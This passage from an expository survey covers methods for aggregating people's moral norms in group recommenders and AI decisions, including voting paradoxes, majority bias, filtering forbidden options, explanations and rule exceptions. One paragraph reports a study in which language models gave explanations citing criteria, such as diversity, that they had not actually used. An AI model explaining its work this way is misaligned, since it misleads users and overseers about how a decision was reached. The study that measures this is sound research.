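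On a version of the Dutch data with 876 residents, the number of groups depended heavily on the tolerance. The researchers set everyone's tolerance at the first, second or third quartile of the distances between residents, or at the maximum distance, rather than asking residents how much they would concede. These settings produced 45, 8, 3 and 1 groups respectively. With 45 groups, one was large and many of the rest contained a single person. With eight groups, one group's favourite policy, becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands, was another group's last choice. At the middle setting, the same procedure split 36 European countries into two groups, one mostly Eastern European but including Italy and Portugal, and the other mostly Western European.

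Tolerances may protect people less than they seem to, because the program compares people's current numbers, which change during the process. A chain of small differences between people can therefore move someone further than their tolerance. For example, five people with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.25 could all settle near 0.5, which is 0.4 away from where the people at either end started.

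### When the group can choose only once

Several group norms are enough if each group can have its own outcome. A travel app can show comfortable routes to some people and cheap ones to others. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different districts, if the groups live apart. But the foundation has money for only one project, and it can't determine which one to fund from three separate norms, however carefully they are described.

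The committee could let the groups vote in proportion to their size, but then the largest group may win every time. In the train data, the comfort group contains two thirds of the people and would decide every dispute. The committee could instead run the p-norm formula again on the group norms, but it would have to choose p again and also decide whether a group of 38 should count as much as a group of 262. Lera-Leri and colleagues mention combining the norms of separate communities as future work. Until someone solves this, clustering is most useful before the decision, because it shows the committee what its members disagree about.

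### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose the committee drops the weights and votes on the rule that a project breaches the charter if it uses personal records and the patients haven't agreed. Three members consider a version of Records that removes names from the files. Ben thinks the form patients sign on admission already covers this use.

| | Are these personal records? | Is consent missing? | Does the project breach the charter? |
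|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Dan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of two conditions and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If each of three members were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the conditions, the dilemma would arise in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9% of the time. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can entirely avoid such problems if it allows every consistent set of views, treats all members alike, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

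The committee can vote on the conditions and apply the charter to the results, which blocks the project, or vote only on the conclusion, which allows it. Voting on the conditions gives the committee reasons that it can publish and apply to the next case, but can overrule most of the members on the question they actually care about.

The dilemma can also corrupt training data. If the foundation records the majority's answer to each factual question along with the majority's verdict, the data will include a project that used personal records without consent and that the committee marked acceptable. A rule learner may then learn an exception that no member believes in.

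### Panels of experts

The committee could refer some conditions to experts, such as whether an outsider could identify patients from files without names. That question has a correct answer, so the experts' vote can be right or wrong. If nine experts are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time.

Adding a level of voting makes the result slightly less accurate. If the nine experts sit on three panels of three, and each panel sends one verdict to a final vote, accuracy falls to 88%, because four experts can outvote five by holding majorities on two panels. If every panel follows its chair, the foundation has only three opinions, and accuracy falls to 78%.

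When the experts' accuracies differ and the foundation knows them, the best weight for an expert who is right with probability q is proportional to ln(q/(1 − q)). One expert who is right 90% of the time then outweighs two who are right 70% of the time. The foundation can't calculate weights this way for the question of whether consent matters, because measuring the experts' accuracy would require already knowing the answer. Kim and colleagues make the same objection to relying on ethicists' verdicts.

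### Averaging the models of a million people

The largest attempt to combine moral views used answers from the Moral Machine website. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues worked with 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person. They proposed four steps:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes of an unavoidable crash.
2. Learn a model of each person's preferences from the answers.
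3. Merge the individual models into one.
4. When a real dilemma arises, use the merged model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

They intended the last step only for dilemmas that no technical measure could avoid and no legal rule could settle.

They also proved that, for the kinds of model they used, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The Borda count and most other common rules choose the outcome with the highest typical utility in the merged model. This is convenient, but it also means that the third step, the merger, largely determines the result, because it fixes how much each person's view counts before the vote takes place.

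Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined merging people's models by averaging their weights. For a population of two groups, each in internal agreement, they counted how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart.

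A simple case shows why. Suppose only two features matter, both groups' weight vectors have the same length, and the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. Let α be the minority's share of the population and θ the angle between the two groups' weights. The minority then wins a share φ/θ of disputes, where

$$\tan \varphi = \frac{\alpha \sin\theta}{1 - \alpha + \alpha\cos\theta}$$

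| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|
| 30° (similar views) | 40% |
| 90° (each cares about a different feature) | 37% |
| 150° (largely opposed) | 26% |
| 170° (almost exactly opposed) | 11% |

When the groups are nearly opposed, most of the minority's weights cancel against the majority's, and the average points roughly in the direction the majority wanted. The minority therefore loses most often when its stakes are highest.

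Strategic answers make the problem worse. Suppose a committee member wants a group weight of 0.4 for privacy, and the other four report 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. An honest answer gives a mean of 0.2, while claiming a weight of 1 raises it to 0.32. But if the other four respond by reporting 0, the mean falls back to 0.2. A majority has more answers to distort, so it can usually win this contest. Feffer and colleagues found that there isn't always a stable outcome, in which the majority and minority each settle on one report and neither gains by changing it, but that when there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

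The median is harder to manipulate. In the same example, it stays at 0.2 whether the member reports 0.4 or 1. The midpoint rule, p = ∞, is much easier to manipulate, because reporting 0.7 produces the 0.4 that the member wanted. So the setting labelled egalitarian also gives people at the extremes the most to gain from exaggerating.

Feffer and colleagues discuss median-based rules and random dictatorship as alternatives to averaging. Random dictatorship follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person, so a 40% minority would win about 40% of disputes over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also aims to give minorities proportional influence, using voting rules that work across a series of decisions. It tested them on Moral Machine data with models of whole countries as the voters, because 13 comparisons per person were too few to model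 individuals accurately. A single model trained on everyone's answers behaved much like ordinary approval voting, which suggests that it favoured majority opinion.

Proportional influence makes sense when the foundation chooses among acceptable projects year after year, but it would be strange for a prohibition. If two of the five members saw nothing wrong with using patients' files without consent, they would get their way in two out of five disputes, and protecting patients in the other three would not help the patients in those two.

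### Overruling a unanimous preference

Combining people's views can even reverse a preference they all share. Suppose two reviewers compare a new records system with a rival project, which both reviewers rate at 0.6 on health and on privacy. The first reviewer gives health a weight of 0.9 and rates the system at 1 on health and 0 on privacy. The second gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and rates the system at 0 on health and 1 on privacy. Each reviewer therefore scores the system at 0.9 and the rival at 0.6.

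If the foundation averages their weights and their readings separately, both values get a weight of 0.5 and the system gets a reading of 0.5 on each. Its group score is therefore 0.5, and the rival wins with 0.6. This breaks the weak Pareto principle, but it isn't obviously a mistake. The reviewers agree only because each rejects the other's view of the facts, so at least one of them is badly wrong about what the system would do. The foundation would do better to settle that factual question before combining their weights and readings.

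In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) found a related reversal when weights change with the circumstances. Their agent combines several ethical theories, weighting each by the share of people who favour it. They argue that these weights should depend on the situation, because a theory that relies on predicting consequences deserves less trust when there is no time to predict them.

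Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin and the right room an unconscious patient, and the robot can save only one. Under the first theory, which has 60% support, the robot adds up consequences. Under the second, which has 40%, it follows a rule to save lives where that rule applies and otherwise calculates consequences too. The robot's computer is too weak to do these calculations reliably, so wherever a theory depends on them, its weight is multiplied by 0.1. The two weights for each room are then rescaled to add up to 1.

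| | Score, left room | Adjusted weight, left room | Score, right room | Adjusted weight, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Second theory | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Combined score | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories rate the left room higher, but the robot goes right. Without the adjustment, the right room would have scored 1.2 and the robot would have gone left. Szabo and Modgil prove that the weak Pareto principle can fail in this way for a broad class of methods that adjust weights separately for each action. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined, and don't regard it as a defect. At the University of California, Berkeley, for instance, men had the higher admission rate overall in 1973, although women had the higher rate in four of the six largest departments,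 because a larger share of the women had applied to departments that were hard to get into.

The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the robot chose well. For the left-hand room, both theories rely on poor calculations, so both weights shrink by the same factor and rescaling restores them to 0.6 and 0.4. The combined score of 2.2 then looks as trustworthy as one based on sound calculations. A method that tracked how unreliable an estimate was might still choose the right-hand room, but with better reason.

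### Who is counted, and who chooses the rule

All these methods begin with a list of people, and the foundation's list leaves out the patients whose files Records would use. Suppose the foundation surveyed twenty of them and each gave privacy a weight of 0.9. Combined with the five members' original weights, these would raise the median from 0.2 to 0.9 and the mean from 0.3 to 0.78. Adding the patients would change the result more than any choice of p did. Only the midpoint would stay the same, at 0.5, because one member had already chosen 0.9.

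Whether countries are weighted equally or by population makes a similar difference in the European data. At p = 1, switching from equal weights to population weights changes the group norm on parenthood by same-sex couples from negative to positive under both values. Neither weighting is neutral, and the survey answers can't show which is right.

Noothigattu and colleagues presented voting as a way to automate ethical decisions when people cannot agree on the true principles. Baum and Slavkovik argued in 2025 that social aggregation only moves the moral choice elsewhere. Someone must still decide whose views count and how much, whether to combine people's reasons or their verdicts, and how far to move towards an outlier. Those decisions can determine whether Records gets the money, and a designer may make them without noticing that they are moral decisions.

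A group may do better to decide how to combine its members' norms than to decide which norms are right. People who will never agree about consent may still agree that each member should have equal influence, and they can settle this in public before they know which project it will favour. Someone who loses under a procedure they accepted has a reason to go along with the result, which they would not have if a designer had imposed a principle.

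This reply is fairly strong for the committee, provided that the committee fixes the rule before anyone submits weights. Once members know the weights, each can work out which exponent p produces the result they want, and they will argue about p instead of consent. The reply is much weaker for the patients, who never accepted the procedure. The members' agreement that it was fair gives patients no reason to accept the resulting decisions about their files.

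## Applying the norms to the group's recommendation

Once the committee has settled its norm and the system knows which options break it, a designer still has to decide at which step to apply the norm. The system can remove forbidden options before or after it counts the votes. It can also subtract a penalty from those options' group scores, or correct each member's preferences before combining them. The same ballots and the same norm can produce different winners depending on this choice.

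### Removing an option before or after the count

Suppose five members rank three options, and the norm forbids A. Three members rank B first, C second and A last. The other two rank C first, A second and B last. To keep the numbers small, let the three places earn 2, 1 and 0 points. (This takes one point per member off every total compared with the earlier scoring, so it never changes a winner.)

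| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count first, then remove A | 2 | 6 | 7 | C |
| Remove A, then count | – | 3 | 2 | B |

Removing A turns C's one-point lead over B into a one-point deficit, although nobody changed their mind about B and C. The two members who prefer C rank A between C and B, so each of their ballots puts C two points ahead with A on the list and one point ahead without it. The other three rank A last, so each of their ballots puts B one point ahead either way.

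The main argument for removing A first is that a forbidden option shouldn't affect which of two permitted options wins. Otherwise C's backers could enter a second proposal that has no chance of approval, just because some members prefer it to B. Late removal also wastes votes if the system counts only first choices. On the foundation committee's original ballots, Ana, Ben and Carla all put Records first. If the system removes Records after counting, Clinic and Meals tie with one vote each, and those three members have no say in which wins. If it removes Records before counting, Clinic wins by three votes to two.

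A's position on the ballots is a weak reason for late removal. Two members ranked A, a forbidden option, above B, which may mean they dislike B intensely, but they may simply like A or have ranked B tactically. A better reason is that late removal can save time. If a reviewer needs a week to check each proposal, the foundation can check only the winner and, if it fails, strike it out and recount the same ballots. This gets most of the benefit of early removal, but a forbidden proposal that never came first would go unchecked and could still affect the result.

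Some voting rules are less sensitive to the order. In a direct comparison, B beats C by three to two whether or not A is on the list. Grandi, Luo and colleagues compare four common rules in *Aggregating CP-nets with unfeasible outcomes*. They name approval voting, where members mark every option they find acceptable, as the only one that irrelevant alternatives don't influence. Even with approval voting, members might approve more options if they knew their favourite was ruled out.

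Shortlists raise the same problem at an earlier stage. The recommender in *Consensus-Driven Group Recommendation on Sparse Explicit Feedback* (2026) starts its candidate list by pooling each member's top few items. If all five committee members rank Records first and the system keeps one project from each, the list contains only Records. Applying the norm afterwards removes Records and leaves nothing to recommend, even though three other projects were acceptable.

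### Penalties and corrected ballots

A penalty on A's group score works like late removal. A has only 2 points, so lowering its total changes nothing, and C keeps the advantage that A's presence gave it.

If the system corrects the ballots by moving A to the bottom of each one, B gets 8 points and C gets 7. Under the Borda count, this always ranks the allowed options in the same order as early removal, because each allowed option gains the same number of points from the forbidden options below it.

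The two methods can give different results when the system corrects each ballot by that member's own norm. Greene and colleagues wanted an operation that would keep agents' preferences consistent with their moral values and stop those preferences from overriding shared ethical principles. The second requirement is necessary. If all five members rank Records first and only Ana thinks it is wrong, moving Records to the bottom of her ballot still leaves it three points ahead of Clinic.

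### How an ethical voter loses

It is now fairly clear that treating ethics as one more voter is not enough, at least for enforcing prohibitions. When all five members rank Records first, it leads Clinic by seven points. An extra ballot that puts Records last and ties the other three projects reduces that lead by two, so Clinic needs four such ballots to win. If fifty members voted in the same proportions, it would need 36, so a designer would have to add ethical voters as the committee grew.

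Extra ballots can also fail when the forbidden option has no chance of winning. In the example with A, B and C, an ethical voter who ties B and C gives them equal points, so C still wins because of A.

An extra voter is better suited to a principle that the group may overrule. If the foundation has a mild preference for projects that use local suppliers, the extra voter's ballot gives that preference some influence over the result without letting it decide everything.

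### Mixing values with practical criteria

Many systems score options on both practical criteria and values, which requires weighting them. López-García, Criado and Such (2026) argue in *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty* that fixing the weights in advance biases the result. Their method uses a range of weights and represents vague moral assessments as approximate numbers.

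The earlier options X and Y show how a range of weights can help. X scored 0.9 on preference and 0.2 on the norm, while Y scored 0.5 and 0.9. If the committee agrees only that preference should get between 30% and 60% of the weight, X's total lies between 0.41 and 0.62 and Y's between 0.66 and 0.78. Y scores higher throughout the range, so the members don't need to agree on an exact weight. If the range extends to 80%, X's total can reach 0.76 and Y's can fall to 0.58, so the winner again depends on the weight. The method reduces the moral judgement involved but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to choose the range.

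Tourism suits this kind of mixing. *Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism* (2025) cites a user study in which people accepted some loss of utility for sustainability, and a simulation in which a recommender promoted less-visited places while keeping tourists satisfied. It also cites a finding that making recommendations fairer to individuals in one group often leaves another group worse off. Sending more visitors to a quiet town is a matter of degree, but a foundation that treats consent as a prohibition should first remove the options that violate it, then use weights to compare the rest.

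### When the options are combinations of features

Removing forbidden options is easy with four projects, but when options are built from many features, members can't rank every combination. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) calls this kind of decision a combinatorial vote. A common shortcut is to vote on one feature at a time, but the winning values may form a forbidden combination.

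Suppose the hospital could give researchers each patient's postcode, birth date and diagnosis. The norm allows sharing any two of these but not all three, which together might identify a patient. Three members vote on each item separately.

| | Postcode | Birth date | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

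Every member voted for an allowed combination, and the majority chose the forbidden one, much as in the discursive dilemma.

Norms that link only two yes-or-no features are safer. Suppose a norm forbids named files without consent. If one majority wanted named files and another wanted to skip consent, at least one member would belong to both, and that member's favourite would break the norm. So if every member's favourite is allowed, the majority's choice is too. Grandi and colleagues show that this holds for any set of two-feature norms, provided that members' preferences about one feature don't depend on another. When they do, the guarantee requires stricter conditions on the members' CP-nets.

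For other cases, Grandi and colleagues propose a procedure called CLA:

1. Put the features in an order that suits every member's CP-net, with parents first.
2. Take the next feature and remove any value that can't lead to an allowed combination, given the choices so far.
3. Let the members vote on the remaining values, then fix the winner.
4. Repeat until every feature has a value.

In the hospital example, the members vote to include the postcode and then the birth date. The system then removes "yes" as an option for diagnosis, and the result is Dan's favourite. If they start with diagnosis and then vote on the birth date, the system excludes the postcode, and the result is Ana's favourite. The members' preferences don't determine the order here, so whoever sets the order chooses the winner.

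CLA runs in polynomial time when the links between features form a tree. With more complex norms, it may have to undo earlier choices. Its result is also not always efficient, so the members could end up with a combination they all like less than another allowed one.

A system can also correct each CP-net before voting. Grandi and colleagues' program works out a member's favourite combination feature by feature, and reverses any preference that, given the choices so far, would leave no allowed combination. For example, a member might prefer to skip consent and to use named files, under a norm that forbids only the two together. If the program starts with consent, it keeps the preference for skipping it and switches the member to anonymous files. If it starts with names, it keeps the named files and switches the member to asking for consent. Both corrections change more than the norm requires.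 The first, for instance, records the member as preferring anonymous files even when the patients have agreed to named ones.

### When every option breaks a norm

CLA reports "No feasible candidate" if no combination is allowed. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, call this an impasse. It could happen if the foundation requires consent, service to every district and published accounts, and only two projects remain.

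| | Consent | Every district | Published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Broken | Met | Met |
| Clinic | Met | Broken | Broken |

A system that minimises the number of broken norms picks Records, while one that ranks the norms by importance, with consent first, picks Clinic. A third approach loosens requirements until a project passes, for instance by accepting one that serves nine districts out of ten. Clinic might then need two concessions and Records one, so the order in which the foundation loosens its norms could determine the winner. Counting broken norms is the hardest approach to defend, since it treats late accounts as equal to a breach of consent.

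Funding nothing is often the safest default, but it may break a norm too, such as a promise to donors.

The remaining possibility is to return the decision to the group. Du's tests of language models give a possible example. When two users kept control over how to combine their ratings, and two common rules favoured different options, the models almost always explained which option followed from which rule and asked the users to choose. Du calls this "structured deferral". Under the same instructions, the models recommended the users' shared favourite in 83 to 100% of cases where they had one, so this was not a general refusal to help.

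Results were less predictable when users let the model choose. With made-up ratings, the three models picked the option with the highest total in 79%, 53% and 81% of cases. In a separate test, repeating the same request changed the selected option in 8 to 20% of cases. Du tested ratings, not norms, but a system could present an impasse in the same way, by listing which project would win if the group relaxed each norm.

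Who receives that list matters, because if all five members want Records, asking them which norm to relax makes it easy for them to drop consent. The foundation would do better to rank its norms before it sees the proposals, and to send any case the ranking doesn't settle to people with no favourite among the projects.

### Accepting the procedure as well as the result

Members may reject a decision because of how the group reached it, even if they like the outcome. In *Social Mechanism Design*, Abramowitz and Mattei model a decision as a combination of the votes, the rule and the result, and look for the combination that the most people would accept. Some people in their model care only about the result, and some only about the rule. Some require both to be acceptable, while others accept the decision if either one is.

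The dispute over when to remove A can serve as an example. Suppose the five members have these views:

| What the member accepts | Remove A first, B wins | Remove A last, C wins |
|---|---|---|
| B, however the group chooses it | Yes | No |
| C, however the group chooses it | No | Yes |
| Early removal, whatever wins | Yes | No |
| Early removal, or a win for C | Yes | Yes |
| Early removal, and a win for B | Yes | No |
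| Members who accept | 4 | 2 |

Early removal is the more acceptable choice here, though not for every committee. How much agreement a system can guarantee depends on what people insist on. Some people don't mind which rule the group used, as long as a rule they approve of would have given the same result. If everyone is like this, there are two possible results, and each person accepts at least one available decision, then at least half the group will accept the best choice. But in votes between a proposal and the status quo, if each person demands both a particular result and a particular rule, the system may only be able to guarantee that two people will accept the decision, however large the group is.

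Choosing the most acceptable rule separately for each set of votes can satisfy fewer people than committing to one rule. *Axiomatic Choice* gives an example with three people, one of whom cares about the result while the other two each insist on a different rule. Each choice of rule appears to satisfy two people, but together the choices amount to a third rule that neither of the people insisting on a rule wanted, so only one person accepts the decisions. Committing to one of the two requested rules would satisfy one person in some cases and two in others.

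These results are mathematical, and the papers don't test them on real committees. Neither the members' acceptance nor the ratings in *Consensus vs. Dissent* account for the patients' interests. Those ratings measured whether people thought a recommendation was fair to all group members, and whether the members would be satisfied and agree. The model in *Social Mechanism Design* can account for the patients' interests because it searches only among feasible results. The foundation can exclude Records from the feasible results and maximise acceptance among the rest.

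### When to show the recommendation

People may respond differently to a recommendation depending on when they see it. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes three options for timing. The system can show its recommendation immediately, which encourages people to accept it without much thought. It can wait until they have made an initial decision, so they have to compare the two. Or it can wait and then ask whether they want to see the recommendation, which prompts them to consider how sure they are of their decision.

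The choice depends on the values that the system should support. For a setting that values good decisions, human learning and human control, Ganapini and colleagues suggest this arrangement:

| AI's confidence | AI has the better record | People have the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | People decide, then see the recommendation | People decide alone |
| Medium | People see the recommendation first | People decide, then choose whether to see it |
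| High | AI decides alone | People decide, then see the recommendation |

Part of the paper instead has the AI show its recommendation first when it is highly confident and has the better record. The arrangement was untested, and the paper lists seven open questions, including whether AI recommendations anchor people's judgement.

For ethical norms, comparing past records has the same problem as weighting experts by their accuracy, because the foundation has no correct answers to check against. A nudge also leaves every option open by definition. Even after a well-timed recommendation for Clinic, the committee could still fund Records, so the system has to exclude Records if it must not win.

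Later experiments give some support for asking people first. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the usual arrangement, where a person sees the AI's advice and accepts or rejects it, with one where the person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Judging separately was more accurate in every dataset. They attribute this to people's difficulty in telling good advice from bad. The foundation could use the same method for factual questions, such as whether a proposal uses personal records. For the vote itself, members should submit their rankings before they see any recommendation, because the recommendation could influence the rankings that the system counts.

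### Explaining why an option is missing

A member whose favourite has been removed from the list will want to know why. But explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy was 37% without help, 50% after people saw the AI's answer and 49% after they saw an explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence. On verbal logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer got 49% right, while those who saw an AI-written explanation got 73% right but still corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. A dispute about a norm is probably closer to the verbal task, although it may have no agreed answer.

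A language model asked to explain a recommendation may also describe a procedure it didn't follow. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four models the ratings of 1,500 invented groups. The recommendations mostly resembled those produced by adding up the ratings, but the explanations often mentioned other criteria. When there were 75 items to choose from, 64% of one model's explanations listed diversity among the criteria it had considered. The items had only numbers for names, so the model had little basis for judging their diversity.

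The system can avoid this by taking the explanation from the calculation. In *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals*, Stratigi, Bikakis and Stefanidis (2026) explain why an item appears by finding past ratings or purchases that, if removed, would keep it from appearing. They warn that if the explanation involves only one member's history, that person may feel singled out. For an excluded project, the system could switch off each norm in turn and check whether the project returns. If Records breaks two norms, switching off one won't bring it back, so the system also needs to test combinations. The explanation then points to norms that apply to everyone, without singling out Dan's ballot.

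Explanations can also reveal too much. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025) notes that researchers have studied how explanations based on voting rules affect privacy and perceived fairness. Telling a five-member committee that Records would have won unanimously reveals how everyone voted. The system can avoid this by removing Records before the members vote, because no one will have voted for it.

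Members also need to know which rule the system really used. *Axiomatic Choice* discusses a rule that picks the option that beats all others in direct comparisons, if there is one, and otherwise picks the Borda winner. When there is no such option, the system might tell a member that the Borda count decided. That explanation is accurate enough for someone who only wants the Borda winner to win, but it misleads someone who wants the group to use the Borda count every time, because different votes would have triggered the other part of the rule. The risk of misleading members grows if the system tailors its explanation to each member's views.

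Abramowitz and Mattei call a decision transparent to a person if they have enough information to check it against their own norm. For Records, a useful explanation might be: "The system removed Records before counting because the hospital won't ask patients for consent." A member can check the fact about the hospital, object to the norm, or question the decision to remove the project before the count. The hospital also learns what it would have to change to be considered again.

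## When a rule should give way to circumstances

The hospital might reply that it can't ask patients for consent. Suppose an infection is spreading, the patients most at risk are unconscious, and their files would show who needs treatment first. The foundation adopted the consent norm to protect patients, but enforcing it here could cause some of them to die.

### Two ways a sound rule fails

Greene and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, strictly applying a rule leads to an unacceptable outcome, as in the outbreak. In the second, the rule gives no answer because its makers didn't foresee the circumstances. For example, a hospital might propose to use a prediction program that a company trained years ago on the hospital's patient files. The project wouldn't involve opening any files, so it's unclear whether the consent norm applies, though patients might still object.

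Ranking the rules would solve some of these problems. If the charter put saving lives above consent, the system could approve the outbreak project without special judgement. But Greene and colleagues point out that an unacceptable outcome doesn't always violate some other rule, so even a complete ranking would miss some cases.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the law is generally a good guide but sometimes breaks down. A good judge therefore needs the virtue of equity as well as a disposition to follow the law. Equity here means using independent judgement to correct or supplement a rule where strict application fails. The judge still starts from the rule and departs from it only when there is a reason to.

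A system that imitated this judge would first have to notice when a rule was failing. It couldn't do that by consulting the rule, so it would need a second standard, such as an estimate of who would be harmed or an account of the rule's purpose. It would also have to recognise cases unlike those the rule was written for, and decide whether to trust the rule or its own judgement. Greene and colleagues see a possible model for that decision in the brain, where one region is linked to quick responses such as "don't kill", another to weighing good and bad consequences, and a third to judging which of the two to trust.

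### When people accept cutting in line

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine, Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and colleagues (2022) studied how people make exceptions to the everyday norm against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a single bathroom (7) or airport security (6). The deli scenarios include a customer who drops his spoon while eating soup and wants another, a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar, and someone who has questions about a catering order for next week.

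Participants answered yes or no to whether the person could skip the line. On a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off), they rated how cutting would affect the first, middle and last person in line, everyone in line combined, and the person cutting. They also judged how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line, and rated how likely the situation was from 0 to 100.

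The share of people who accepted cutting in line varied by degrees from one scenario to the next, so people weren't applying a simple rule. Under "never cut," they would have said no in every scenario. Under "cut only if you don't want the main service," the scenarios would have split cleanly in two, and the customer with questions about next week's catering could have cut while the diabetic customer could not.

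People's verdicts were most closely linked to their rating of what would happen if everyone cut. The worse they thought that would be, the less acceptable they found the act. This resembles the generalisation test that Kim and colleagues derive from philosophy, but the finding describes how people seem to think. Awad and colleagues conclude that people follow rules by fast, automatic thinking and use slower thinking to decide when to override them. They divide the slower kind into reasoning about outcomes and reasoning about what everyone could agree to, such as when you take coffee from a colleague's desk because you know the colleague would agree.

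The data fit this account, but they also fit the possibility that people decide first and then rate the consequences to match. Half the participants rated the consequences before giving their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the consequences when they gave their verdicts. But with only about fifty people per order in each place, the test could have missed a moderate effect, and it can't show whether the ratings produced the verdicts.

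Verdicts also differed between the airport and the other two places, which the researchers took as a sign that people think about airports in a fast, rule-based way. But the four reasons for cutting in line that the researchers compared from each place weren't the same, so people may have found the airport reasons weaker.

*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a related set of scenarios that added a classroom and varied whether cutting in line defeated the line's purpose. The customer who dropped his spoon has already waited his turn, so giving him another spoon doesn't let him avoid the wait that everyone faces. A system imitating Aristotle's judge would need this kind of second standard.

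### Predicting people's verdicts

An ordinary CP-net has nowhere to put this reasoning, because all its features are things people have preferences about. The researchers therefore extended it to a SEP-net, which has three kinds of variables:

- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting.
- Evaluation variables hold a person's estimates of the consequences.
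- Preference variables hold the verdict, which can depend on the estimates, on the scenario directly, or on both.

The net represents fast thinking as a direct link from scenario to verdict, and slow thinking as a link that passes through the estimates. It does not compare outcomes from different scenarios, because people don't choose between scenarios such as a deli and an airport.

In a later summary of the study, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) compared two versions, SEP-Table and SEP-SVM, with standard machine learning. SEP-Table sorts people's ratings into four groups, from lowest to highest, and looks up the verdict most people in each group gave. SEP-SVM replaces the lookup tables with support vector machines, which learn a boundary between "yes" and "no". In each of five rounds, they trained each method on four fifths of the data and used it to predict the rest.

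| Method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 0.02 seconds |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 78.7% | 0.11 seconds |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 0.26 seconds |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 0.30 seconds |
| VORACE (a group of neural networks) | 71.7% | 182 seconds |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | 6.2 seconds |

The best version of the SEP-net only tied with XGBoost on accuracy, although the summary presents the SEP-net as outperforming standard methods. Its advantages are faster training and a structure that people can inspect.

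Two features of the test make the task easier than applying equity would be. The program received each person's own ratings of the consequences, while a system deciding about a hospital would have to estimate them itself. The program also learned from other people's verdicts on the same 25 reasons. The net includes the reason as a variable, and its tables have no entry for a reason that never came up in training, although a new kind of excuse is where a judge would need equity.

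### Switching between two policies

Another approach learns one policy for reaching the goal and another for following the norm, then uses an orchestrator to select between them at each step. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) tested this on Pac-Man in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. The player earns 10 points for each dot eaten and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. After eating a special capsule, it can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers chose "don't eat ghosts" as the norm.

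They taught the program this norm through demonstrations. They trained a player with a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, had it make a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error, and recorded 100 demonstrations. The program used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from these, then learned a policy that maximised it. This norm-following policy ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, compared with a maximum possible score of 1,370 without eating ghosts. The policy trained only on the game's own points averaged 1,676.

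The orchestrator is a contextual bandit that chooses between the two policies. It sees only the distance to the nearest edible ghost, and learns from this reward:

$$r = \lambda\left(r^C + \gamma V^C\right) + (1-\lambda)\left(r^R + \gamma V^R\right)$$

Here r^C is the immediate reward under the learned norm and r^R is the immediate reward in the game. V^C and V^R are each policy's expected future rewards from the next position, and γ discounts them. The designer sets λ, the weight on the norm.

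The player ate many ghosts with λ at 0.215 or below and almost none with λ above 0.22. After the researchers rescaled the learned reward to match the game's, eating a ghost carried a learned penalty of about 930 and earned 200 points in the game. If only that step counts, the two balance at λ = 200/1,130, or about 0.18, which roughly explains why there is a threshold. The real threshold is probably a little higher because the formula also counts future rewards.

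For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the norm-following policy whenever at least one ghost was edible and the points policy otherwise. Noothigattu and colleagues value the transparency of this approach, because an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment. If they had merged the two rewards or the two sets of demonstrations earlier in the process, an observer would have seen only one policy.

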